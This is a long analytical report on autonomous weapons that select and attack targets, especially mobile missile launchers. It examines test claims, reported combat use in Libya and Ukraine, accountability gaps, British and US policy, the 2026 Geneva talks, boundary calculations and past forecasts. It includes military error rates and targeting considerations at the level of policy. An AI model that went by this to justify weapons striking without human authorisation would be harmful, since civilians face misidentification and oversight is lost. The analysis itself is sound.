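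In this account, people choose the criteria for ranking targets before the flight. The drone updates the ranking during the flight and can switch to a more important target without asking anyone. A commander who approves such a mission knows what kinds of vehicle the drone may attack, and in what order of preference, but not which vehicle it will attack. If the chosen vehicle disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the place where it last detected the vehicle and resumes the pursuit when it detects it again.

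That last ability can also turn target lock into target selection. Suppose a launcher drives behind a barn and a similar vehicle comes out on the other side. Software that recognises types may follow the second vehicle because it cannot reliably distinguish it from the first. If a person had picked the launcher, their decision would now apply to a vehicle they had never looked at. This is harmless on a range with a few known vehicles, but it could matter a great deal where one army's vehicles are mixed with another's, or with civilian ones.

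Scaleout's text is promotional. It places the mission "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. The company reports that the system kept pursuing its target through gaps in detection, and gives some figures for speed and precision. It does not say how many flights the system made, how often the software misidentified something or whether the range contained decoys. One successful attack is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

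The company is more candid about unfamiliar conditions, admitting that fog challenged its detection software and that camouflage or new types of target will make recognition worse. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, as saying that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, which is consistent with the radar benchmarks. His remedy is to retrain the software on battlefield data and send out new versions, perhaps several a day.

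Frequent software updates could well help, but each one makes earlier test results, such as the false alarm rate, out of date. The data from the front also need correct labels. A unit that wrongly believes it destroyed a launcher would train the software to make the same mistake. Aircrews made that mistake about 80 times in 1991.

Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* shows that ALMA was still a concept when Bofors presented it. Tom's Hardware found no NATO order or combat use. According to TechRadar, BAE's announcement of the January event does not mention the strike.

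### Claims of autonomous attack in combat

The first widely reported claim of such an attack concerned Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used drones and loitering munitions in 2020 to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among these weapons and wrote that they were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. News reports presented this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

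The panel itself did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or anyone killed that way. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that an operator has to select the target. The weapon was in Libya, and the panel believed it could attack by itself. But it is an inference that somebody used it in that mode, and the panel's report does not give the evidence needed to confirm it.

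The evidence about the V2U, a Russian attack drone, is better because people have taken captured ones apart. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2Us and concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It adds that Russia has kept developing the drone while using it, despite civilian casualties.

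Examining a captured drone can establish what sensors, computer and radio it carried, which narrows down what it could have done. For example, a drone with no control link cannot have had a pilot at the end of its flight. But it might have flown to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, as many long-range drones do, and software found on board might have been switched off in a given attack. Ukraine is also a party to the war and has reasons to publicise Russian weapons that kill civilians. CSIS was therefore right to say "likely", but its finding remains the strongest public evidence that a force has used a weapon of this kind against ground targets in Ukraine.

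The civilian casualties also don't show whether the drones selected their targets autonomously. The same wreckage may result from a drone mistaking a family car for a military vehicle, a drone flying accurately to the wrong coordinates, or a pilot who did not care about hitting civilians. To attribute the deaths to autonomous selection, investigators would have to know what the software had recognised and when.

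Claims from the Ukrainian side are mostly advertisements or official announcements. Resilience Media reports that Huless is developing software that identifies and tracks targets without operator input, and that it is already in the field. The report may be accurate, but it does not establish who authorises an attack. Ukraine's defence ministry praises the LITAVR drone, whose guidance system "identifies the target" and steers to impact while the operator controls only the speed. This could be another form of target lock, because the announcement does not rule out that the operator marks the target first.

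Percentages can mislead in the same way. In June 2026 the ministry said that a company had automated 95 percent of an interceptor drone's attack sequence. UNIAN reports that a person chooses the enemy drone and orders the attack, and the machine does the rest. The figure apparently describes the share of the work that is automated, and a person still makes the whole targeting decision in the remaining 5 percent.

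Journalists covering the Ukrainian side have found less autonomy than advertised. Maila's *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of frontline reporting last updated in January 2026, reports that most drones still need a human pilot and that no publicly known drone in the war automates every step of an attack. This does not necessarily contradict the CSIS finding about the V2U, because a person still loads a V2U with instructions and sends it towards a particular area. The two descriptions may differ mainly in which steps they include.

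Video of an attack seldom shows what was steering the drone, because a dive on a truck looks the same whether a pilot, a target lock or a recognition program is in control. The best evidence would be the weapon's record of what it detected and who authorised the attack. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that a complex weapon system would probably need such a log for later legal inquiries. A loitering munition that keeps its log on board destroys it along with the target, and if the link was jammed, a copy may never have reached anyone.

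## Responsibility and the rules on human control

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack. Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Its drafters assumed these would be people, but the treaty does not specify how long before impact they must decide. A government that requires human approval for each attack on a missile launcher is therefore mostly following its own policy, which it can change without other countries' agreement.

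### What the law allowed in 2011

In paragraph 507 of the 2011 note, the planners at the Ministry of Defence first described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor authorises an attack, believing on the information available that it would satisfy the law and the rules of engagement, the attack is legally no different from one by a crewed aircraft. The planners said that an attack without the supervisor could also be "entirely legal" if certain conditions were met. Besides distinction and proportionality, the controlling system would have to assess military necessity, which limits force to what a legitimate military purpose needs, and humanity, which forbids unnecessary suffering.

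The planners named no system that could do this, and they expected testing and certification to be extremely expensive and slow. They also said the attack must satisfy the rules of engagement, which can require human involvement even where the law does not.

Some weapons already fired without a person approving each shot, such as the automatic guns that shot down incoming rockets and mortar bombs in Afghanistan. The ministry argued that a person could not respond in time and that the damage from not firing outweighed the expected harm to bystanders. Neither reason applies as easily to attacking a launcher. A commander usually has at least a few minutes to decide, and a suspected launcher, unlike an incoming rocket, may turn out to be a farmer's lorry.

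Critics of autonomous weapons want the law to require more. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, observes that the arguments for "meaningful human control" are largely the same as those for a ban. One is that machines could not apply distinction and proportionality as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. Test results could overturn that argument for some targets, but they could not settle who is responsible for a wrongful death.

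### The last person to give an order

In paragraph 510, the ministry placed legal responsibility on the last person to issue the command authorising a specific activity. This rule suits a drone crew that fires at a vehicle on the screen. The rule also assumes that the system behaves predictably after the command, so the ministry wanted the responsible person to keep supervising long, complex missions.

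Suppose an officer sends an aircraft on a six-hour search for launchers, and in the fifth hour it kills a farmer in a lorry. The officer gave the last order, but before the village market opened and the roads filled. A supervisor who received hourly reports and let the search continue would be easier to hold responsible, because that person knew about the traffic and could have stopped the mission.

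The planners also considered the suggestion that liability might be unclear between the pilot, the designer and the regulator. They replied that designers have met their responsibilities once the aviation authorities certify the aircraft. But they added that certification covers matters such as whether a weapon damages the aircraft on release, not how a force uses the weapon. A defect in the recognition software could therefore go unexamined. The separate legal review that the treaty requires for new weapons could catch the defect if the reviewers receive test results from the kind of country where the aircraft will fly.

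### Turning legal duties into engineering requirements

For a fuller discussion, the note refers readers to *Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems set by Legal Issues* (2010), by Tony Gillespie and Robin West of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British government's military research organisation. *Drone Laws* (2011), an article by Drone Wars, a British group that campaigns against armed drones, quotes the paper's main argument. Gillespie and West ask which of the "authorized entities" in the chain of command could legally become non-human. They think that people are good at subjective, qualitative decisions and machines at quantitative ones, and that engineers therefore have to turn the qualitative legal criteria into quantities.

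The ministry recommended much the same method in 2011, with legal duties listed as requirements alongside the usual technical ones. If the target is a launcher, the duty to verify might become a limit on how often the software may mistake civilian lorries for launchers. The duty to cancel might become a limit on the number of seconds between detecting a pedestrian and steering the weapon away. Engineers can test both, but they cannot derive a figure for "excessive" civilian harm this way. A person has to supply that figure, which brings back the dispute over limits set in advance.

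The method is useful even where it fails, because it shows which duties nobody can turn into testable requirements, and decisions that depend on those duties should stay with a person. Drone Wars acknowledges that Gillespie and West did not propose building a fully autonomous armed system and that they wrote that one might never be acceptable. Gillespie (2015) sounded more confident in *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict*, where he claimed that a properly planned procurement process can produce systems that comply fully with humanitarian law.

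Gillespie developed the approach further in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022). Its main requirement is that an enquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. To achieve this, engineers divide the system into a hierarchy of units, which may be people or machines. Each unit answers to one superior and has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking that superior. If an action's effect is uncertain or the action would exceed the unit's limits, the unit refers the decision to its superior. If it finds no safe action, it goes into a fail-safe mode.

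A drone might then be authorised to search for a launcher and follow it, but not to fire. If jamming cuts the link, the drone cannot refer the decision to anyone and has to break off. The alternative is to authorise the drone, before take-off, to attack as well. The method identifies the person who gave that authority, but does not establish whether giving it was wise.

Software that keeps learning makes this harder. Gillespie warns that a unit whose behaviour has changed may respond to a request in a way its superior did not expect. He accepts unpredictable behaviour inside a unit as long as hard limits confine what the unit can do. A limit such as "do not leave this area" is easy to enforce from outside, but "do not attack civilian lorries" is not, because the unit would have to apply that limit itself and might misrecognise the lorry.

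### Errors that nobody could foresee

In 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. Criminal law generally punishes people for what they intended or recklessly risked. A program can do neither. A commander who had no reason to expect its mistake has committed no crime, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier.

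The victims could try to sue instead, but the study expected such suits to fail, according to a summary by the Library of Congress (2015). The military has immunity in some countries, the cases would be expensive and slow, and the complexity of the software would make it hard to prove that the weapon was legally defective. Even a successful claim would not carry the public condemnation of a criminal conviction.

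Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a human can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human takes part. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them, as is a commander who knowingly uses the weapon unlawfully. This is right about deliberate and reckless conduct, but the objection concerns honest mistakes.

The law already leaves many honest human mistakes unpunished. After the Uruzgan attack, officers received reprimands, and the inquiry into the Kabul strike found no violation of the law of war. Fatal errors by drone crews rarely lead to a conviction. Article 91 of the protocol still makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, but the party has to pay compensation only for violations, and only where the case demands it.

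Many machine errors are also easier to foresee than the objection implies. In the earlier example of a launcher among 280 civilian vehicles, the aircraft attacked a wrong vehicle 69 percent of the time. A commander who knew that figure could hardly call a driver's death unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which driver would die. Testing reduces the number of errors nobody answers for, because the people who approve the weapon then know what risk they are accepting. But this gives a force a reason not to test its software, since it could then plead ignorance. The rules would therefore have to treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

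Even careful testing would miss some errors, and for those the gap in responsibility is real. The gap also affects the inquiry after an attack. Investigators asked the Predator crew's controller what the convoy might have done to prevent the attack, and his answer revealed how he had been thinking. If a program's log survives, investigators can examine it and run the same images through the program again, but this may not explain the error.

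Gillespie's 2022 paper describes a different solution for road vehicles. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended that the organisations that supply and maintain a car's driving system should be responsible when the car is legally autonomous, and that the driver should be responsible otherwise. If the same approach were applied to weapons, the supplier might be responsible for recognition errors and the commander for the choice of time and place. Governments could write this division into their contracts, though military immunity might still prevent victims from suing.

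### British policy

In a 2011 note, the ministry committed, as a matter of policy, to keeping humans in the command and control of weapons. The chapter containing this commitment also described some attacks without human approval as legal. The ministry has since withdrawn the note and its 2017 replacement, along with their narrow definition of autonomy. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, attributes the lack of agreed definitions partly to the interests of those who write them.

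A later definition is broader. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. An aircraft that uses machine-learning software to choose a launcher as its target would probably qualify, even though it does not understand its commander's intent.

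The ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time or control through limits that people set beforehand. The policy therefore doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack, and a weapon that searches a small area under strict limits might satisfy it.

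British policy may have changed again since. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news report from 72news.ru, mentions in one sentence that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This report is second-hand and gives no details, so it is weak evidence of a change, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2022 wording still describes the government's position.

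### The American directive

American policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, also permits weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service dates the directive's first edition to November 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

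The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons and situations. A person need not control the weapon by hand, but can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. So that this decision is informed, the directive requires adequate training, periodic review of doctrine, and controls that trained operators readily understand.

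Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before a force fields them. The directive exempts several groups from this extra review:

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an unmanned vehicle against enemy equipment | No |
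| Jammer that selects enemy equipment by itself and applies no lethal or physical force | No |
| Aircraft that searches for launchers and attacks them by itself | Yes, unless waived for urgent military need |

The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that it made armed ground robots easier to develop. The exemption does not cover weapons aimed at people. It also would not cover a long-range search for launchers, because the aircraft would be hunting targets rather than protecting itself.

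A drone that uses target lock to follow a truck after losing its link to the operator is semi-autonomous under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, because a person selected the truck. If the drone lost that truck and chose another, it would be selecting a target by itself. The directive's 2012 edition required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to prevent this when communications fail.

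According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 edition is the latest known.

CSIS wants the revision to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definitions, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a person approves a list produced by software, however little time they spend on each entry. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite.

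Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy would manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for reviewing and verifying these weapons into law. Only Congress could repeal such an act, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

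Targeting doctrine has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished edition that the military approved in April 2026. The new edition describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It also warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, which the directive does not make a permanent rule.

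### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed common rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes it as a set of "elements for an instrument". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts left its legal nature undecided.

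The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol is still possible, but the decision imposes no new restrictions.

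Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and that participants settled on "develop". It also reports that most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. In earlier rounds, both governments argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Because the conference decides by consensus, a few objectors can block what a large majority wants.

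That majority is substantial. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution the month before calling for a negotiated instrument. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity in Geneva. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

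An aircraft that attacks missile launchers would not necessarily fall under such a ban. It targets a vehicle, though the crew may well die in the attack, so the main question would be whether its behaviour is predictable enough. If it is, the weapon would be restricted instead. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed limiting such weapons to objects that are military by nature, to situations without civilians, and to a restricted area and duration, with a human able to supervise and switch them off. An attack on a launcher in an empty desert could meet most of these conditions. It would no longer meet the condition on civilians if the launcher reached a village, and in jammed airspace nobody could switch the weapon off.

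### Limits on area and time

US Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross (2020) described how a force can combine limits on the weapon with control of its surroundings and human supervision. A strict version of this approach would allow autonomous attack only by software certified for one type of target and terrain, inside a mapped area, until a fixed time.

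This gives a commander something definite to approve. Planners can study the area almost as they would study a fixed target, and testers can check the software against similar ground. Each software update would need a new certificate.

The boundary is difficult to apply to a mobile target. Suppose a commander permits attacks on launchers for 30 minutes in a square of desert ten kilometres on each side, with a village just outside. A weapon is one minute from impact when it commits to a launcher 500 metres inside the boundary. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher can cross the boundary after 45 seconds and be about 170 metres beyond it when the weapon arrives.

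The law of war is the same on both sides of the boundary, so an attack does not become unlawful just because the weapon follows a launcher across it. But the commander's knowledge of who is nearby does not extend past the boundary. If the weapon is allowed to follow the launcher out, the boundary limits only where attacks begin. Otherwise, the weapon must turn away or destroy itself somewhere harmless.

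A weapon that cannot turn away needs a margin inside the boundary, at least as wide as the distance the launcher can travel during the weapon's flight:

| Time from commitment to impact | Width of the margin | Share of the square left for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 0.2 km | 92% |
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 75% |
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 36% |
| 7 minutes | 4.7 km | Less than 1% |

The hypersonic missile that the RAND researchers proposed would have taken about seven minutes to arrive, so the square would be almost useless unless the missile could check the launcher's position and break off the attack near the end of its flight. A weapon that can still turn away 18 seconds before impact needs only the narrow margin, however long its flight.

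The boundary also does not protect civilians inside it. With one civilian vehicle per ten square kilometres, the square contains about ten. If the software recognises launchers 90 percent of the time and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a launcher, the search formulas give about a 5 percent chance of a wrong attack. If the launcher has already left, that rises to almost 10 percent, because only civilian vehicles are left to find. With only a time limit, the search would still continue for the full 30 minutes. Permission should therefore also end when the launcher leaves, which requires someone or something to notice that it has gone.

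With a working link, the weapon could keep the launcher in view while a person decided whether it should continue towards the village. If jamming cut the link, the weapon would have to give up the pursuit at the boundary, and an enemy who had worked out where that was could escape by driving across it. The weapon also needs to determine its position to stay within the boundary, and the jamming that cuts its link may block satellite navigation too.

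## Forecasts of when autonomous attack will be feasible

Military planners have forecast when autonomous attack will be feasible since at least 2003, and their dates range from 2015 to 2047. Much of this spread comes from using the same phrase for different events. An aircraft that "can attack by itself" may have hit one vehicle on a test range, or it may have a government's permission to find and attack targets in a war, and many years can separate these events.

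### Four events

For a mobile target, at least four events are worth keeping apart:

| Event | How somebody could establish it | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range hit: a machine selects and hits a mobile target on a test range | One successful flight | The Swedish ALMA test in January 2026 |
| Crew standard: among civilians, the machine makes no more mistakes than a trained crew | Many cases with known answers, given to both | No published trial |
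| Clearance: the weapon passes legal review and certification | A decision by government lawyers and certifying authorities | Only for narrow tasks, such as shooting down incoming shells |
| Permission: a government lets its forces use the weapon | An order or a published policy | Possible under American policy; Russia has probably used such a weapon |

Brimstone arguably achieved the range hit years before ALMA, if a missile counts and if it does not matter that a crew had already found the column of tanks.

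The events need not happen in this order. An army under heavy attack may permit a weapon that makes more mistakes than its human crews do, because jamming prevents it from using those crews. An army could also refuse to permit a weapon that performs as well as a crew, because allies or voters object to it.

A hit on a test range is weak evidence that a system meets the crew standard, because the testers choose the ground, keep civilians away and can try again the next day. Legal clearance covers only particular uses. For example, the legal review of the automatic guns used against incoming shells in Afghanistan did not clear any weapon to search for and attack lorries.

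The Ministry of Defence's 2011 note contains a flowchart, adapted from a US Navy model, for choosing between a crewed and an unmanned aircraft. The flowchart has separate boxes for whether autonomous operation is technically feasible and whether it is legally feasible. Paragraph 311 combines the two questions by predicting that unmanned aircraft will have the "ability" to attack mobile targets with appropriate proportionality and discrimination. This comes closest to the crew standard, but the paragraph does not predict that a British government would permit such attacks.

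The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. In April 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Atomics, the American maker of the Predator B drone, said the aircraft could fly under remote control or "fully autonomous". The company was describing flight, but a reader could easily think it meant attack. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes how people overestimate how well an "autonomous" system will work under jamming if it secretly depends on an operator, and underestimate what a "remotely operated" system might do alone if it can also select targets.

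### The three estimates of 2011

The Ministry of Defence note gives three estimates relevant to autonomous attack. Unmanned aircraft would attack mobile targets independently "probably not much before 2030". Artificial intelligence, which the planners thought a machine would probably need in order to judge discrimination and proportionality, would arrive in five to fifteen years. Software would become able to recognise difficult objects, such as one particular vehicle in a queue of traffic, "over the next 2 epochs".

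Each epoch lasted five years. The planners finished the note in March 2011, during Epoch 1, which ran from 2011 to 2015. They expected software to recognise difficult objects by the end of 2020 if they counted that epoch, or by the end of 2025 if they did not.

This estimate has the clearest basis of the three. The planners expected progress to come mostly from the civilian markets for photography and augmented reality, and said that onboard computers would have to improve considerably. As they expected, today's recognition networks grew largely out of civilian work on ordinary photographs, but the planners were too optimistic about the result. Recognition software still fails often in unfamiliar places and has difficulty with a vehicle in a queue of traffic.

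The planners gave little basis for the estimate for artificial intelligence. In paragraph 508 they presented it as a consensus and noted that some estimates were far later, but they cited no survey and named no expert.

Other passages in the same note conflict with the forecast in paragraph 508. In paragraph 612 the planners expected early civilian breakthroughs towards self-aware systems, probably within the next two epochs. In paragraph 623 they called artificial intelligence "unlikely before the next 2 epochs". If they meant before the end of those epochs, it would not arrive until 2021 at the earliest, or 2026 if they were not counting the current epoch. That would rule out at least half of the range in paragraph 508. A footnote mentions an argument that artificial intelligence had already arrived, but that few people recognised it because it differed from human intelligence. The note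 was not a consensus position, so these conflicts may reflect different contributors' views.

Whether the estimate came true depends on which of these meanings is used. AI systems in 2026 write software and hold long technical conversations, which many people in 2011 would have called artificial intelligence. But experts still dispute whether any of them meets the definition in paragraph 623, a human-like capacity to think that equals or exceeds our own.

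### Whether the dates fit together

The 2030 date fits the early part of the forecast range for artificial intelligence much better than the late part. The ministry would have fourteen years to turn artificial intelligence into a weapon if it arrived in 2016, but only four if it arrived in 2026. Four years is very little for a system whose software the planners expected to be slow and extremely expensive to certify. They had a recent example in Watchkeeper, an unarmed British Army surveillance drone that was already running very late, partly because its manufacturer had not supplied the required proof that it was airworthy.

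The planners also had a financial reason for 2030. In paragraph 710 they wrote that much of the technology in the note already existed in experimental systems, or would within about five years, but that Britain could not afford it that soon. Apart from the planned Scavenger drone, they expected no significant new programme before 2030. Even if a breakthrough had come in 2016, the equipment budget would already have been committed. On this reading, the forecast in paragraph 311 is partly about what Britain could afford.

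In paragraph 612, the planners also thought that ordinary automated systems, built from many cooperating programs, might come to do broadly the same things as self-aware ones and be easier to certify. If so, independent attack would not have to wait for artificial intelligence, but they gave no date for this.

"Probably not much before 2030" is also a lower limit. An aircraft that met the crew standard in 2022 would have proved the forecast wrong, but meeting it as late as 2060 would still be consistent with the forecast, because the planners promised only that it would happen "eventually". As of late 2026, no public evidence contradicts the forecast, but this is a modest success, because anyone who expected the technology never to work would have the same record.

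Two imagined scenarios in the note give an idea of what the planners had in mind for later decades. In one, set between 2031 and 2040, swarms of aircraft the size of a hand hide in buildings across a vast city. Their software can identify known terrorists and attack them "when authorised". Even in a story about the 2030s, then, the planners kept an authorisation between recognising a target and attacking it. (They stressed that the scenarios were meant to provoke thought and did not represent the ministry's view. They also expected the whole note to have a life of about 18 months, with events overtaking much of its detail in that time.)

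### Robots as the norm by 2025

In August 2003, U.S. Joint Forces Command announced a study called "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop". According to the command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), a small group named Project Alpha was examining robots that could replace people in many, if not most, combat functions "by as early as 2025". The command no longer exists, and a reference librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) could not find a copy of the study in the Pentagon's technical archive.

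*Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, gives a fuller account of the forecast, which was that autonomous, networked robots "may be the norm rather than the exception by 2025". Gordon Johnson, who led the team, included supply vehicles, ambulances and minesweepers among these robots, as well as weapons, so the forecast was much broader than attacks on mobile targets.

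Under Johnson's three conditions, the robots would have to be at least as good as humans for national security, take people out of danger, and save money. If the evidence did not show savings, the military would have to reconsider. His first condition resembles the crew standard, but he did not explain how to measure it.

The team saw power supply as the greatest obstacle, and Johnson also worried about jamming. AFCEA does not list recognising civilians among the team's concerns, but one of Johnson's examples shows why it should have been there. In it, a machine in a city would locate a gunshot to within a metre and return fire in a fraction of a second, so that "anyone who would shoot at our forces would die". The shot's location does not establish who else is in the room, or whether the shooter has already fled and left a child at the window.

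Project Alpha also wanted the Pentagon to set up an office to coordinate military robotics. Johnson complained of a "can't do" loop, in which people who think something is impossible never fund the work that would make it possible. A confident date helps to break that loop, which is a reason to expect dates on the early side even if the forecast is sincere.

By the end of 2025, robots that attacked by themselves were not the norm. CSIS writes that every current drone, ground robot and unmanned vessel depends on a continuous link to a person who identifies targets and fires. That claim is too strong, given target lock and CSIS's own finding about Russia's V2U. CSIS is also arguing for a change, since it wants armed forces to acquire machines that can work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Still, its description of the typical drone shows that the 2003 forecast failed, unless the word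 "may" in the forecast meant that it was not a firm prediction.

### Two dates from one American plan

In 2009 the US Air Force published a plan for its unmanned aircraft that ran to 2047. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that the service planned to have such drones operational by that year. Five years later Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the same plan anticipated "automatic target engagement" between 2015 and 2025, more than twenty years earlier than the date Engadget gave.

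The main passage on the subject in the US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* helps to explain how this happened. It predicts that by 2047 machines could observe, orient, decide and act within millionths or billionths of a second. It also predicts that advances in AI will let machines make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input", but the passage gives no year for this. A reporter could easily have used the date in the plan's title instead.

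The planners treated permission as a separate question from technical feasibility. They wrote that before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to settle whether it was appropriate, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to impose. They wanted those discussions soon, so that policy would guide the technology's development instead of following it. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons three years later.

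If leaders did agree, commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one. Humans would be "on the loop", monitoring the machines and able to override them instantly. An instant override needs a working data link, so the plan's most ambitious passage does not quite cover the jammed airspace discussed in paragraph 311.

Commanders' trust in the machines would grow gradually until it approached their trust in people. This is close to the crew standard, but trust can differ from accuracy. For example, a crew may trust software because it has worked a hundred times in the desert, and then use it in a city, where it may be less accurate.

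The US Air Force had already replaced the plan when the magazine's article appeared in April 2014. The new plan, *RPA Vector* (2014), is dated 17 February of that year and covers the period to 2038. In the article, the defence consultant Rebecca Grant also reports that air force officials expected that, at some point in the decade after 2015, AI would let unmanned systems make the complex decisions needed for full autonomy.

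Grant was more interested in whether autonomous attack would be permitted. Pentagon policy favoured autonomous weapons that defend a base or a ship, and she asked whether an autonomous strike on a missile site before launch could also count as defence. She expected that accepting autonomy only for defence would soon become "too small a fig leaf". Her question matters for mobile launchers because a government could permit autonomous attacks on them by calling the attacks defensive, without announcing a change in principle.

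Other officers predicted more autonomy in flight but ruled it out for the decision to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* quotes Colonel Brandon Baker, who was in charge of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, as saying that having people physically fly each Predator and Reaper "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot on the loop, supervising a whole fleet of small aircraft, but a human would still decide on airstrikes.

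The most recent of these American documents, *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), is a student thesis by a serving air force major. It compares four types of system in a possible war with China. Hetherington found some use for all four but recommended giving priority to fully autonomous munitions and to aircraft with a human on the loop, in time for military plans centred on 2035. He gave lower priority to reusable fully autonomous aircraft. If his advice were followed, paragraph 311 could stay unfulfilled for years while expendable weapons did the same job, because the British definition of an unmanned aircraft excludes most of those weapons.

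### Statements from 2026

Recent statements are more about whether autonomous attack should be allowed than when it will be feasible, and the speakers have interests of their own. Scaleout's chief executive has admitted that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. Because drone makers have products to sell, this admission is more credible than his company's advertising. It also implies that hitting a target on a test range does not show that a system meets the standard applied to human crews.

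The Pentagon has an interest in reassuring the public about human control now while keeping the option of completely autonomous systems later. Its officials and its April 2026 targeting doctrine together serve both aims.

Critics want to stop autonomous attack from being permitted, so they have little reason to argue about when it will be technically feasible. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia pushed through late changes to the non-binding Geneva text of September 2026, including to the section on human judgement and control. Speaking to Reuters, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots complained that these last-minute changes had greatly weakened the product of three years' work. Her organisation campaigns for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons, so she would be disappointed by almost any voluntary text. But the changes to the section on human control are a better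 sign of what the two governments want to remain free to do than most of their public forecasts.

### The forecasts against the four events

| Made | Forecaster | Predicted event | Predicted year | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | U.S. Joint Forces Command | Autonomous robots as the norm in combat | As early as 2025 | Range hit achieved; crew standard not shown; clearance and permission far too limited to make them the norm |
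| 2009 | US Air Force | AI makes combat decisions without necessarily needing human input | During a plan that ran to 2047 | Range hit achieved; crew standard open; clearance narrow; permission left to political leaders |
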